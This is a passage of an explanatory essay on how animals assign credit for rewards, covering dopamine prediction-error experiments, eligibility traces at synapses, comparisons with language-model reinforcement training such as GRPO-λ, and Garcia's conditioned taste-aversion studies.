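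The researchers used a second procedure, blocking, to rule out the possibility that the burst is A's prediction of food and that silencing it left the rats with no prediction to learn from. If A already predicts food, a rat learns little about a new sound that accompanies A, because the food is no surprise. If the laser erased that prediction, the food would become surprising again and the rat would learn about the new sound. But rats learned as little about a sound when the laser silenced dopamine at the start of A as when the laser came later, and they learned much more about a control sound paired with a cue that hadn't predicted food. So the burst at the cue works as an error that drives learning, and the prediction itself must be somewhere else.

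Of the evidence on dopamine, this comes closest to directly demonstrating bootstrapping, but what the rats learned remains in doubt. The review *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* accepts the finding but places it among several that challenge the idea that dopamine is a pure value signal. A rat might learn that C leads to A, and only later combine this with its knowledge that A leads to food. Or it might associate C directly with going to the food port. Either way, C would not need to acquire a stored value of its own.

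Whatever the mechanism, the rats learned to approach a food port when they heard a sound that had never led to food. Bootstrapped credit strengthens whatever produces a sign of reward, even when no reward follows. The language model's confident sentence in the first section got undeserved credit in the same way.

### Teleporting a mouse towards its reward

In addition to brief bursts, many experiments show dopamine climbing over several seconds as an animal approaches a reward. Because value also rises on the way to a goal, some researchers took these ramps as a sign that dopamine represents value itself, perhaps to motivate the animal to keep going. A TD error, by contrast, depends on how fast predicted value is changing and hardly at all on how high it is.

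Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, used virtual reality to test whether dopamine represents value or the change in value. Head-fixed mice watched a corridor move past at constant speed and received water near its end. Occasionally, the scene jumped forward to a point 70% of the way along. If dopamine represents value, it should step up to the level for the new position, regardless of the jump's length, and keep rising from there. If it represents the change in value, it should show a short burst that is larger for longer jumps.

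Dopamine activity in the mice burst after the jumps, peaking at 2.25 times the top of the normal ramp after a long jump and 1.35 times after a short one. When the scene froze, the activity fell to its baseline, although the mouse was as close to the water as before, and it burst again when the scene moved on. The fall is weaker evidence, because it would also have occurred if the mouse took the pause to mean the trial was over. In another test, the corridor moved at double or half speed. Value at the goal should be the same at any speed, but the ramp was higher in the fast corridor and lower in the slow one. Jumps and changes of speed had no such effect in mice that had never received a reward in the corridor, which rules out simple surprise at the change in the scene.

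The ramp is still puzzling, because a mouse that knows the corridor perfectly shouldn't have any prediction errors in it. With a constant discount, the value gained at each step would exactly offset the discount, and the TD error would be zero until the end. A ramp requires the predicted value to curve upwards more steeply than that. Kim and colleagues found signs of an upward curve when they moved mice forward by the same distance from three different starting points, and the moves nearer the goal gave larger bursts. They suggest that a mouse that can see the goal approaching has little uncertainty about its distance from the water, unlike one that has to count the seconds after an odour.

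Researchers also disagreed about whether ramps start in the firing of dopamine neurons, because one group had found them in dopamine release but not in VTA spikes. The 19 neurons that Kim and colleagues identified did ramp, by about 1.9 spikes per second on average. This increase is small compared with the neurons' response to reward, but slow sensors exaggerate gradual changes and flatten bursts. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, a 2022 study of navigation in virtual reality, also interprets both bursts and ramps as prediction errors.

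The time between trials affects dopamine ramps, which this theory didn't predict. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice ran down a virtual hallway for sucrose, and the researchers varied only the gap between trials. The mice ran about equally fast before the reward in both conditions, but dopamine ramped only when the gaps were short. The response at the start of the hallway was larger when the gaps were long. A TD error easily explains the larger response, since a mouse that has waited a long time expects less just before the trial begins. Explaining the missing ramp requires an extra assumption, such as that the gap changes how steeply the mouse discounts future reward or how well it tracks its position.

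Teleporting a mouse shows what dopamine represents at a given moment, but not how the mouse learned the value of each place, since a Monte Carlo learner's predictions would also jump at a teleport. A 2023 experiment examined this learning in rats foraging in a maze whose paths and rewards kept changing. The researchers used the rise of dopamine along each path as a measure of the value of each place, and tracked how those values changed after a reward. Value spread back progressively along the path the rat had taken, as it would in TD learning. It also changed in parts of the maze that the rat had not just run through, which suggests that rats use an internal map to infer how a reward affects the value of other places. Rats appear to do both, so a theory in which all credit travels back one state at a time would be incomplete.

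### A circuit that takes differences

To compute a TD error, a brain has to compare its present prediction with the one from a moment ago. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, located this step in the connection from the striatum to the dopamine neurons.

The first experiment used no natural rewards. Mice smelled an odour, and on 75% of those trials a laser then stimulated dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens, at a strength matched to a drop of water. Over weeks of training, dopamine in the five mice came to show the classic pattern of a response to the odour, a dip when no stimulation followed, and a smaller response to stimulation when the odour had preceded it. Over the same period, the odour had a growing effect on striatal cells with the D1 type of dopamine receptor, but not on those with the D2 type. The D1 cells didn't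 respond to the dopamine itself, so they behaved like a store of predictions.

The next step was to play artificial predictions into the circuit. In untrained mice, Campbell and colleagues drove the D1 cells with seven patterns of light, including steady trains of pulses, a rising ramp and a falling one, and recorded dopamine. If V is the activity of the D1 cells, a TD error in continuous time is

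dV/dt + (ln γ) V

The first term is the rate of change of V. The second is zero if γ is 1, and otherwise it subtracts an amount proportional to V. Dopamine followed this formula closely. It rose sharply when the stimulation began and dipped when the stimulation stopped. During a long steady train, the rate of change is zero and only the second term remains. Dopamine accordingly settled below its baseline, and it fell further for stronger trains.

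The circuit behaves like a filter with two phases: recent activity in the D1 cells quickly increases dopamine, and slightly older activity decreases it after a delay. The combined effect roughly tracks current D1 activity minus activity a moment earlier. A model of this kind accounted for 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data not used to fit it, and more complicated models did no better. The D1 cells are inhibitory, yet the dopamine neurons' burst peaked within a tenth of a second of D1 activation, so the D1 cells probably act by inhibiting other inhibitory cells, though nobody has yet traced that route.

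The balance between the two phases determines the discount. One estimate of γ for the dopamine neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens is 0.53 per second, at which a reward ten seconds away keeps about 0.2% of its value. Another group estimated γ at 0.9 per second, which would leave the reward with 35% of its value. Both estimates imply a short horizon, whereas language-model training commonly uses no discount.

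This region also affects dopamine responses when the reward is natural. The researchers used a drug to silence it in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour. Dopamine neurons then responded less to the odour and much more to the expected water, but their response to unexpected water did not change. This is what we would expect if the region supplies the prediction.

In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, a news report for The Transmitter (Mesa, 2026), Princeton computational neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw praised the work and said it was "amazing" how much the prediction-error model had explained. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham wanted evidence that the stimulation can change an animal's choices, since the mice had shown only small facial movements. The learned response to the odour was also small, at about 5% of the response to unexpected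 water.

This experiment is the best evidence that the brain computes the TD error from a prediction, without needing a reward. It did not test whether a learned response to one odour can train a response to an earlier odour, which would show that the circuit bootstraps. It is unclear whether a learned response as small as 5% could do this.

### Looking back from the reward

The most developed rival theory proposes that animals learn backward, from rewards to the cues that came before them. A child who hears an ice-cream van's chimes could learn to predict ice cream from the chimes, or could wait until there is ice cream and then work out what usually came before it. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals mainly learn in the second way. In their model, adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), the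 animal looks back over a decaying memory of recent events after a meaningful event such as a reward. It estimates how often each cue came before the reward, and subtracts how often that cue would have been in memory at any random moment. Dopamine then signals whether the current event has a causal link with a meaningful one.

Looking back can still yield predictions, by simple arithmetic:

share of cues followed by reward = share of rewards preceded by the cue × (number of rewards ÷ number of cues)

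If a cue sounds 100 times and there are 50 rewards, all of them after the cue, the backward share (rewards preceded by the cue) is 100% and the forward share (cues followed by a reward) is 50%. The animal needs no chain of states to span the delay between cue and reward, which removes the least plausible part of the 1997 model. It also does most of its learning when something important happens instead of at every instant, which saves a lot of computation when rewards are rare.

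Jeong and colleagues devised eight tests for which their model, ANCCR, and the standard TD account predict different results, and reported that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens followed ANCCR in all eight, in every animal. In one test, mice received only unannounced drops of sucrose, and their dopamine responses grew as they received more drops. Under the standard TD account, the responses should be largest at first and, if anything, shrink as the animal gets used to the place.

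Contingency degradation, which adds extra rewards between trials, allows a sharper comparison. Suppose food follows a cue three times in four, and the experimenter then adds free food between trials. Food still follows the cue as often as before, but the cue now provides little information about when food will come. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, trained rats with two cues for two different foods and then also gave one of the foods for free. The rats became less likely to approach the food port after the cue for that food. Dopamine responses changed in ways that a standard reinforcement-learning model couldn't easily explain, and a causal-learning model did better. A loss specific to one cue is hard to explain with a signal that carries only value, since free food raises the general expectation of reward and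 should have reduced the effect of both cues.

A TD model can account for the effect of free food between trials if it treats the gap between trials as a state with its own value. The error at the start of a cue is the value of the cue minus the value of the state just before it. Free food raises the value of the gap, so the error at the cue falls even though the cue is as reliable as ever.

A 2025 study in mice tested this reply against ANCCR by adding extra rewards, either without warning or after a separate cue. Both additions reduce the share of rewards preceded by the original cue by the same amount. If that cue preceded all 30 rewards in a session and the experimenter adds 30 more, it now precedes only half of them. But licking and dopamine responses to the original cue fell when the extra rewards came without warning and stayed the same when they followed a separate cue.

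The researchers concluded that the result conflicts with ANCCR and fits TD learning with a suitable representation of the gap. A modeller could make the representation "suitable" by choosing states after the fact to fit the data. Their partial answer was that recurrent neural networks they trained with TD errors developed similar states without anyone specifying them. TD learning does better than ANCCR on this test, but this version represents the animal's beliefs about its situation in more detail than the version that failed the earlier tests.

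Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that the circuit found by Campbell's team doesn't "totally rule out" his model, because ANCCR also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one. If he is right, both sides accept that dopamine neurons compute a difference, and the remaining dispute is over which quantity they compare and how the brain learned it.

A 2026 study raised a different difficulty. In the usual TD model, an animal learns a certain amount from each pairing of cue and reward, so more pairings mean more learning. In the study, one group of mice got a tenth as many pairings as another over the same total time. They learned about ten times as much from each pairing, so the two groups learned equally well overall. Dopamine responses to the cue scaled the same way. A TD learner with a fixed learning rate doesn't explain this, but a model that works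 backward from each reward and learns more from rewards that are far apart does.

A TD learner would match the data if its learning rate grew with the time between rewards, but nothing in the TD formula explains why it would. Shorter gaps between rewards would also raise the value of the waiting period and so shrink the error at the cue, but it would be a coincidence if this effect produced a factor of ten. The finding is a serious objection to the standard model of learning speed. It bears much less on bootstrapping, which concerns the source of the credit for each update rather than the size of the update.

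### A learning rate, or a signal about more than value

Dopamine might instead be the learning rate, the number that multiplies the error in the TD rule. In experiments published in 2023, researchers tracked the movements of mice from their first day of learning to expect a reward. Mice with stronger initial dopamine responses to the reward developed useful behaviour faster, but they didn't develop a dopamine response to the cue any faster. Artificially triggered dopamine release, matched to natural levels, had effects that value learning couldn't explain. The data fitted a model in which the animal adjusts its policy directly and dopamine sets how much it learns from each attempt.

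For a single rewarded action, the two accounts are hard to tell apart, since a larger error and a larger learning rate both mean more learning. But when dopamine falls below its baseline, a negative error should reverse earlier learning, while a low learning rate should only slow new learning. The results of Campbell's team also seem to favour an error. A learning rate needs an error to multiply, and in their experiment the odour came to evoke dopamine without any natural reward. But those responses were tiny, and another group had found none. Dopamine could well play both roles, one in the striatal regions that store predictions and the other in those that shape movement.

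Other experiments cast doubt on whether the error is about value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers triggered bursts of dopamine while rats were learning which events go together. If a burst signals more value than expected, the cue before it should become valuable. The cues did not become valuable, but they became associated with whatever came next, even when that was another cue with no value. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented the reward before the cue and found that dopamine was also needed for what rats learned from this order, including which particular reward the cue went with. They treat dopamine as a general teaching signal for links between events.

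These results weaken the claim that dopamine carries a single number for value, but a learner can bootstrap predictions of other things. It could predict how much of a given flavour, sound or place is still to come, and use the same TD formula to correct each prediction from the next one. Some theorists have proposed a generalized prediction error of this kind, with value as one feature among many. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) object to a different part of the standard model, which since 1997 has represented a trial as a single chain of moments. They recorded VTA dopamine neurons in rats that received several rewards per trial, and varied the timing and identity of one reward. A single chain fails in this task because a surprise about one reward disturbs the predictions of all the others. An animal could instead make several predictions in parallel, each with its own errors.

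If the brain's prediction errors also concern what will happen next, they partly resemble the errors used to train a model to predict its surroundings. This makes the analogy with a reasoning model's critic looser, because a critic outputs only one number, the expected score.

### How strong is the case for bootstrapping?

There is good evidence that dopamine in the ventral striatum follows changes in an animal's prediction, at least over a few seconds and in simple tasks. The teleportation and D1 stimulation experiments both show this, using different methods. Neither shows how the animal learned the prediction.

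Two findings favor bootstrapping more strongly. A Monte Carlo learner, which waits for the final reward and then updates every moment of the delay at once, would not easily produce the gradual shift seen in mice. The silencing experiment in rats is stronger evidence because it manipulated dopamine directly. It showed that a burst of dopamine at one cue was necessary for normal learning about the cue before it, in a phase without food, when a Monte Carlo learner would have had nothing to learn. Together with a circuit that can compute the required difference, these findings make it likely that some bootstrapping takes place.

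It is unknown how much of an animal's credit assignment relies on bootstrapping. Rats in the 2005 study behaved as if each error reached far back along a trace, rats in the maze study inferred values for places they hadn't just visited, and mice given few pairings learned more from each pairing than any fixed step-by-step rule allows. No experiment has yet created a prediction artificially at one cue, let only the resulting dopamine response act on an earlier cue, and shown that the earlier cue gains value. The best evidence could therefore still be explained by rats learning from a chain of events they remember and working out the rest when tested.

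## How does a synapse stay eligible for credit until dopamine arrives?

Neurons communicate in electrical pulses, or spikes, that last a few milliseconds, while the reward for an action often comes a second or more later. By then the synapses (connections between neurons) that helped produce the action are no longer active. Dopamine spreads over many synapses at once, so it can't target only those. It can credit the right synapses only if something still marks them when it arrives.

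The usual theoretical answer is a three-factor rule. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, illustrate it with an animal that turns left at a T-junction. Cells in the hippocampus fire because the animal is at the junction, and cells in the striatum fire to start the left turn. At the synapses between these two groups, activity on both sides supplies the first two factors and leaves a temporary chemical mark called an eligibility trace. The right-turn cells stay silent, so their synapses get no trace. The trace alone doesn't change a synapse's strength. If the turn leads to food, a burst of dopamine, the third factor, reaches all these synapses but strengthens only the ones with a trace.

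### Two equations and three delays

Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write the rule as two equations:

de/dt = η f(x) g(y) − e/τ

dw/dt = e · M(t)

In the first equation, x is the activity of the sending cell and y is the state of the receiving cell, such as its voltage. The functions f and g convert these into numbers, and η is a learning rate. Paired activity raises the trace e, which decays with time constant τ. In the second equation, the synapse's strength w changes at a rate equal to the trace times the third factor M. If M stands for dopamine relative to its usual level, a dip in dopamine makes M negative and weakens a marked synapse.

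Suppose the trace's time constant τ is 1 second and paired activity raises the trace to 1 at time 0. After t seconds, the trace has decayed to e^(−t). A very short burst of dopamine of total size 1 at that moment changes the synapse's strength by e^(−t).

| Dopamine arrives after | Change in strength |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.607 |
| 2 seconds | 0.135 |
| 5 seconds | 0.007 |

The same burst has 90 times as much effect after half a second as after five seconds. In the brain, dopamine also takes time to clear. *Dopamine modulation of spike-timing-dependent plasticity for spatio-temporal spike pattern detection*, a 2026 modelling study, uses a time constant of 1 second for the trace and 0.2 seconds for dopamine. Spreading the same total amount of dopamine out like this makes every change in the table a sixth smaller, because the trace keeps fading while the dopamine acts.

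The best time constant for the trace depends on how long actions take. Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who reaches for a bottle and succeeds on the third try. If the tries are a second apart and dopamine arrives a second after the last one, a 1-second trace gives them credit of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.37. A 10-second trace gives 0.74, 0.82 and 0.90, so the two failures get nearly as much credit as the success. With a 0.1-second trace, the successful reach gets less than 0.0001. Theorists used this reasoning to estimate a trace of roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds for simple actions when there were hardly any measurements.

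### The window in the striatum

Yagishita and colleagues measured the window at single synapses in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014). They worked on cells in the nucleus accumbens, where many inputs arrive on tiny bumps called dendritic spines. They used a laser to release glutamate, the usual excitatory transmitter, at one spine, then made the cell fire three spikes. They repeated this pairing ten times in one second. At a chosen delay, they used light pulses to make nearby dopamine fibres release dopamine for about 0.3 seconds. They compared the spine's volume, which indicates the synapse's strength, before and after 15 such trials.

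Pairing without dopamine had no lasting effect. The spine grew only if dopamine came about 0.3 to 2 seconds after the start of the one-second pairing, and it grew most at 0.6 seconds. Dopamine that came before the pairing or 5 seconds after it began had no effect. Gerstner and colleagues count from the end of the pairing, which puts the latest effective dopamine at about 1 second. In *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*, Shindou, Shindou and colleagues tested for the same kind of hidden trace with electrical recordings from adult mouse striatum.

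Unlike the exponential curve in the equations, the measured window opens late. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) explains this shape with a computer model of the chemistry inside the spine. In the model, paired activity lets in calcium, which primes an enzyme called AC1 after a lag of about 0.3 seconds. The priming fades over roughly 2 seconds, and dopamine can switch the enzyme on only while it is primed. In the 2014 experiments, a drug that blocks AC1 stopped the next step of the reaction in the spines. The cause of the lag is unknown, so the modellers had to build it into the model.

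Multiplying a trace by dopamine is also too simple a rule for the striatum as a whole. Broadly, cells with D1 dopamine receptors promote an action, and cells with D2 receptors hold it back. *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* (Gurney, Humphries and Redgrave, 2015) drew on recordings in which whether a synapse strengthened or weakened depended on the receptor type, the dopamine level and which cell fired first. Urakubo and colleagues' model predicts that in D2 cells, a dip in dopamine after paired activity strengthens the synapse. If so, a disappointing result would both erase earlier learning and strengthen the synapses that suppress the action.

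### Which actions fall inside the window

A trace that lasts a second or two marks everything the animal did in that time, useful or not. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, observed the effects of this in freely moving mice. They used data from a wireless motion sensor to sort each mouse's spontaneous movements into more than 30 types. Whenever the mouse made the one movement they had chosen, they stimulated its dopamine neurons with a laser for 0.6 seconds.

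The chosen movement became more common after only 10 to 15 stimulations. At first, so did similar movements and whatever the mouse tended to do in the roughly 1.2 seconds before the laser came on. Behaviour that typically followed the stimulation didn't increase. With more repetitions, the extra movements became less frequent because they didn't reliably trigger dopamine by themselves.

In a harder version, dopamine came only after the mice made two target movements in the right order, with any gap and any other behaviour in between. Of 15 mice, 14 learned the sequence. Those that naturally left a long gap between the two movements took longer to learn, and they tended to improve suddenly in sessions where the typical gap fell below 2 to 4 seconds. These slower mice singled out the second movement first and the earlier one later. TD(0) also assigns credit from the end backwards, but these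 mice needn't have used predictions, because the earlier movement could have gained credit once the gap was short enough for its trace to last until dopamine arrived.

Dopamine can respond to a familiar cue that predicts reward. If the cue follows an action within a second, the dopamine can arrive while the trace is still strong, even if the reward comes much later. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (Cesarano, 2026), a hypothesis about teaching methods, argues that the first reliable sign of reward, such as praise or a token, must therefore come within the window of 0.3 to 2 seconds, but the reward itself can come later. No such cue follows a meal that makes an animal ill hours afterward.

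### Longer traces in the cortex and hippocampus

Traces last longer in other parts of the brain, and different chemicals act on them. Gerstner and colleagues describe an experiment by He and colleagues on slices of visual and frontal cortex. The researchers activated the inputs to a cell just before or just after making it fire, then applied a chemical messenger at various delays. When the input came first, noradrenaline strengthened the synapse if it arrived within 5 seconds but not after 10. When the input came second, serotonin weakened the synapse if it arrived within 2.5 seconds but not after 5. These synapses seem to have two traces, one for strengthening and one for weakening, each with its own messenger. Dopamine helped strengthen synapses in frontal cortex but had no effect in visual cortex.

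Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen's *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine* found that dopamine could reverse the direction of learning after the fact in the hippocampus. A synapse would normally weaken after about eight minutes of pairings in which its input arrived just after the cell spiked. When dopamine began up to a minute after the pairings, the synapse strengthened instead, provided its input stayed weakly active. But the dopamine lasted about ten minutes, so it is a poor model of a brief burst. Gerstner and colleagues suggest that this process may have more to do with stabilizing memories than with crediting single actions.

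The hippocampus also has a faster process, behavioural-timescale plasticity. A single plateau potential, a long surge of voltage sustained by calcium, can turn a neuron there into a place cell, which fires when the animal is in a certain area, its place field. The plateau strengthens inputs that were active within a few seconds of it. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (Cone and Shouval, 2021) models this with one trace for strengthening and another for weakening. The plateau converts both into lasting change. In the model, a faster mouse forms a wider place field because it covers more ground while the traces last.

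In Cone and Shouval's two-factor rule, the trace depends only on the sending cell. Gerstner and colleagues argued that the receiving cell must also be partly active, and predicted that input to one synapse alone would be too weak to set a trace. In *Dendritic, delayed, stochastic CaMKII activation in behavioural time scale plasticity*, Jain, Nakahata and colleagues (2024) later delivered five pulses of glutamate to a single spine, waited 0.75 seconds, and injected current into the cell. The synapse became 90% stronger, while neighbouring ones hardly changed. This favours the two-factor rule, although the voltage inside the stimulated spine may have been much higher than elsewhere in the cell.

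Jain and colleagues also tested a leading candidate for the trace, an enzyme called CaMKII that can stay active for several seconds. In *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) had found that a mutation shortening the enzyme's activity badly impairs this kind of learning. But Jain and colleagues detected no CaMKII activity during the pairing. It appeared 10 to 100 seconds later across whole stretches of the cell's branches, and blocking it 15 to 30 seconds after the pairing prevented the strengthening. The enzyme is therefore necessary for the strengthening but probably isn't what marks the synapse.

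These experiments are good evidence that synapses can keep a record for seconds, but they are weaker evidence about learning from success. Jain and colleagues got nearly the same strengthening when the current came before the glutamate, so a synapse can be strengthened by an event that its input came too late to cause. Gerstner and colleagues think plateaus may follow surprising or rewarding events, but according to *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* (2025), the signals that control plateaus seem to be largely random.

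More recent work has extended these findings without settling the mechanism. In *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*, Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025) followed the same neurons for seven days as mice learned a task. They saw signs of behavioural-timescale plasticity when place cells first formed and again when the cells returned on later days. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, a 2026 overview, still lists as open questions which molecules read out such long traces and whether the process occurs outside this part of the hippocampus. In October 2026, Cesarano still relied on the 2014 window for the striatum.

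### The trace in a language model

REINFORCE, the basic rule behind outcome-reward training, has the same structure. In the layer of a language model that produces the token scores, each weight connects a unit with activity h to one possible token with probability p. If the model samples that token, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weight is

h × (1 − p)

and if it samples another token, the gradient is −h × p. Either way, it is the activity on the sending side times the difference between what the receiving side did and what it was expected to do. This is a special case of f(x) g(y) in the trace equation.

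| | Three-factor rule | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| What marks a connection | Paired activity | Gradient of the sampled token's log-probability |
| What happens to the mark | It fades within seconds | It adds to a running sum that doesn't fade during the response |
| What converts it into change | Dopamine, M | Outcome score minus baseline, R − b |

With uniform outcome credit, a language model learns by something like a three-factor rule whose eligibility trace has an infinite time constant, so the first token of a 23,000-token response is as eligible for credit as the last. An animal couldn't use such a trace, because its life isn't divided into responses, and one meal would reinforce everything it had ever done. Language model training avoids this by starting a new sum for each response.

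The match is much looser in the deeper layers of the model. There, backpropagation works backwards through the layers above to compute how a small change in each weight would have altered the probability of the sampled token. A synaptic trace records only that the cells on both sides were active, whether or not their activity affected the action. Gerstner and colleagues put backpropagation in a separate class of rules, in which every neuron receives its own error signal through a finely tuned feedback circuit. Some theorists have proposed approximations of backpropagation that a brain could use.

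The trainer also keeps an exact record of the trajectory. It can store every token and recompute each gradient after the score arrives, while a synapse has to combine several seconds of activity into one fading quantity. The model's earlier text also remains part of its input as it writes, so at token 5,000 it can still correct a choice it made at token 50. The nearest equivalent in an animal is continuing neural activity that keeps the earlier event in mind, which Gerstner and colleagues mention as another way to bridge a delay.

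### Putting the decay back

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, added decaying traces to the training of reasoning models. They started from an identity that rewrites Schulman's advantage estimator as

Σₜ δₜ Σₗ (γλ)ˡ ∇ log π(yₜ₋ₗ)

where l counts tokens back from position t. As in TD(λ), each error reaches earlier tokens in shrinking amounts. With λ at 0.99 and no discounting, the trace falls to about a third after 100 tokens and to 0.7% after 500, about what is left of the 1-second synaptic trace after 5 seconds.

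GRPO has no critic to compute real TD errors, so Parthasarathi and colleagues used the answer's group advantage in place of δ at every token. This is like releasing the same burst of dopamine after every token instead of once at the end. An early token then gets credit from all the bursts that follow it, while the last token gets credit from only one.

For a 500-token answer, the table gives a token's total credit in the first update after sampling, as a multiple of the answer's advantage. The values use λ = 0.99 and are taken before any division by length. The "recent" version uses the ordinary decaying trace. The "both" version also keeps the opening tokens eligible throughout. The "weight" version uses no traces and multiplies each token's own update by the sum of the decay factors up to that point.

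| Token | GRPO | Recent | Both | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 99 | 500 | 1 |
| 250th | 1 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Last | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 |

Despite its name, the "recent" version gives nearly equal credit to most of the answer and much less to the last hundred or so tokens.

Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. GRPO-λ had the higher average accuracy for every model:

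| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 33.4% | 34.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 33.5% | 36.3% |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA, 3 billion | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 42.9% | 45.1% |

The models also earned more reward during training, but training was less stable and moved them further from their starting point. All the tasks were mathematical, and nobody knows whether the gains carry over to larger models.

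Better credit assignment probably does not explain these gains. In tests on the two smallest models, the trace and weight versions performed about equally well on average, though one gives less credit to the end of an answer and the other gives less to the beginning. If it mattered much which tokens got the credit, their results should have differed. GRPO-λ also made the raw updates larger and limited negative advantages to −0.1, so wrong answers counted for less. Either change could have helped regardless of the traces.

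The "both" version, which gives by far the most credit to the opening, consistently beat GRPO and sometimes beat "recent". Parthasarathi and colleagues favoured early tokens because GRPO's baseline estimates the chance of success from the start of the problem, so it becomes less accurate as the answer goes on. But this inaccuracy adds noise, not bias. A simpler explanation for the result is that early tokens often set the approach that later ones follow.

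A trace that favoured recent tokens would work badly on such problems. Suppose a model chooses the right method at token 50 of a 500-token solution, and the rest is routine. With one score at the end and λ at 0.99, the decisive token would get 1.1% of the credit that goes to the last token, even if the last token only closes a bracket. Favouring recent tokens does help when a sound solution goes wrong late, because the good opening then receives little of the penalty. But the error could still be thousands of tokens before the final answer, in which case it would receive little of the penalty too.

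In an animal, a short eligibility trace works well because dopamine can respond as soon as expected reward changes. If a language model had an accurate critic, the estimated chance of success would jump at token 50, and a short trace would credit the tokens that caused the jump. A trainer with only a final score has no comparable reason to favour the tokens nearest the end.

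## How do animals link an illness to food eaten hours earlier?

Animals that fall ill hours after eating a food learn to avoid its taste, often after a single meal. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion. A synaptic trace that fades within seconds can't link the meal to the illness.

The psychologist John Garcia came across this kind of learning in the 1950s while studying the effects of radiation on rats at a US Navy laboratory. Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that low doses seemed to do little except make the rats drink less, and only in the radiation chamber, where their water came from plastic bottles instead of glass ones. Garcia suspected that the water tasted different. When he and his colleagues sweetened the water in the chamber with saccharin, the rats drank much less of it.

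Moment-by-moment bootstrapping would be far too slow to produce this learning. With TD(0) and one update a second, a rat would have to fall ill 1,800 times before the illness changed the learned value of a taste from 30 minutes earlier.

A much longer eligibility trace could link the illness to the food in one trial, but it would also link it to unrelated events. For a trace to keep 1% of its strength after eight hours, its time constant must be about 1.7 hours, and such a trace would still have 75% of its strength after half an hour. The rat would blame almost everything it had seen, heard and done in the half hour before it got sick. Garcia's best-known experiment showed that rats are much more selective.

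### Bright-noisy water and tasty water

In 1966, Garcia and Robert Koelling trained thirsty rats, in groups of ten, to drink from a spout. Each lick delivered flavoured water and set off a light and a noise at the same moment. Some groups then became ill from X-rays or from lithium chloride, a salt that served as both flavour and poison, according to Eelen (2018) in *Classical Conditioning*. Other rats received an electric shock. After several days of training, Garcia and Koelling tested the cues separately, using "tasty" water with no light or noise and "bright-noisy" water with no flavour.

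| Punishment | Tasty water | Bright-noisy water |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Rats avoided it | Little or no avoidance |
| Shock | Little or no avoidance | Rats avoided it |

A tendency to notice tastes more than lights can't alone explain the crossed result, because the rats would then have avoided the tasty water after shocks too. Nor can illness being a harsher punishment than shock, because they would then have avoided both kinds of water after illness. Domjan adds that the result shows as much about fear as about poison, since the rats readily connected a shock with a light and a noise but not with a taste.

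The experiment had no control groups, and critics suggested that the rats might not have linked the punishments to what came before them. Illness might make a rat wary of any new taste for a while, and a shock might make it wary of any new light or noise. Domjan and Van Miller later found that both effects exist but don't last. To rule them out, they gave each rat one pairing of a light or a taste with either illness or shock, then the other punishment a day later, so that every rat had experienced both before the test several days afterwards. The rats almost completely avoided a taste that had come before illness and a light that had come before a shock. They showed no sign of having learned to link a taste with shock or a light with illness.

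Taste can also help animals link other cues to illness. In *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* (1981), Garcia describes rats that learned to avoid an odour if illness followed at once, but not if it followed 30 minutes later. When the odour was paired with a taste, the rats later avoided the odour on its own, even if illness had followed two hours later. Hawks that fell ill after eating a black mouse then refused both black and white mice. But if the black mouse had also tasted different, they avoided black mice on sight and still ate white ones.

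### Eight hours but not twenty

Garcia, Frank Ervin and Koelling tested the effect of delay in a second 1966 paper. They gave rats sweet water and then, after various intervals, injected them with a drug that causes nausea. According to Garcia's summary, delays of up to 30 minutes had little effect on the strength of the aversion. Rats short of thiamine (vitamin B1) came to drink more sweet water when a beneficial injection of thiamine followed it, and a 30-minute delay again made little difference.

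Learning theorists of the time assumed that reinforcement had to be immediate, but the paper stated that immediate reinforcement "is not a general requirement for all learning". Two leading journals rejected it. One researcher who had spent years on delayed reinforcement called the findings "no more likely than birdshit in a cuckoo clock", as quoted in Gradowski's *From fringe to mainstream*.

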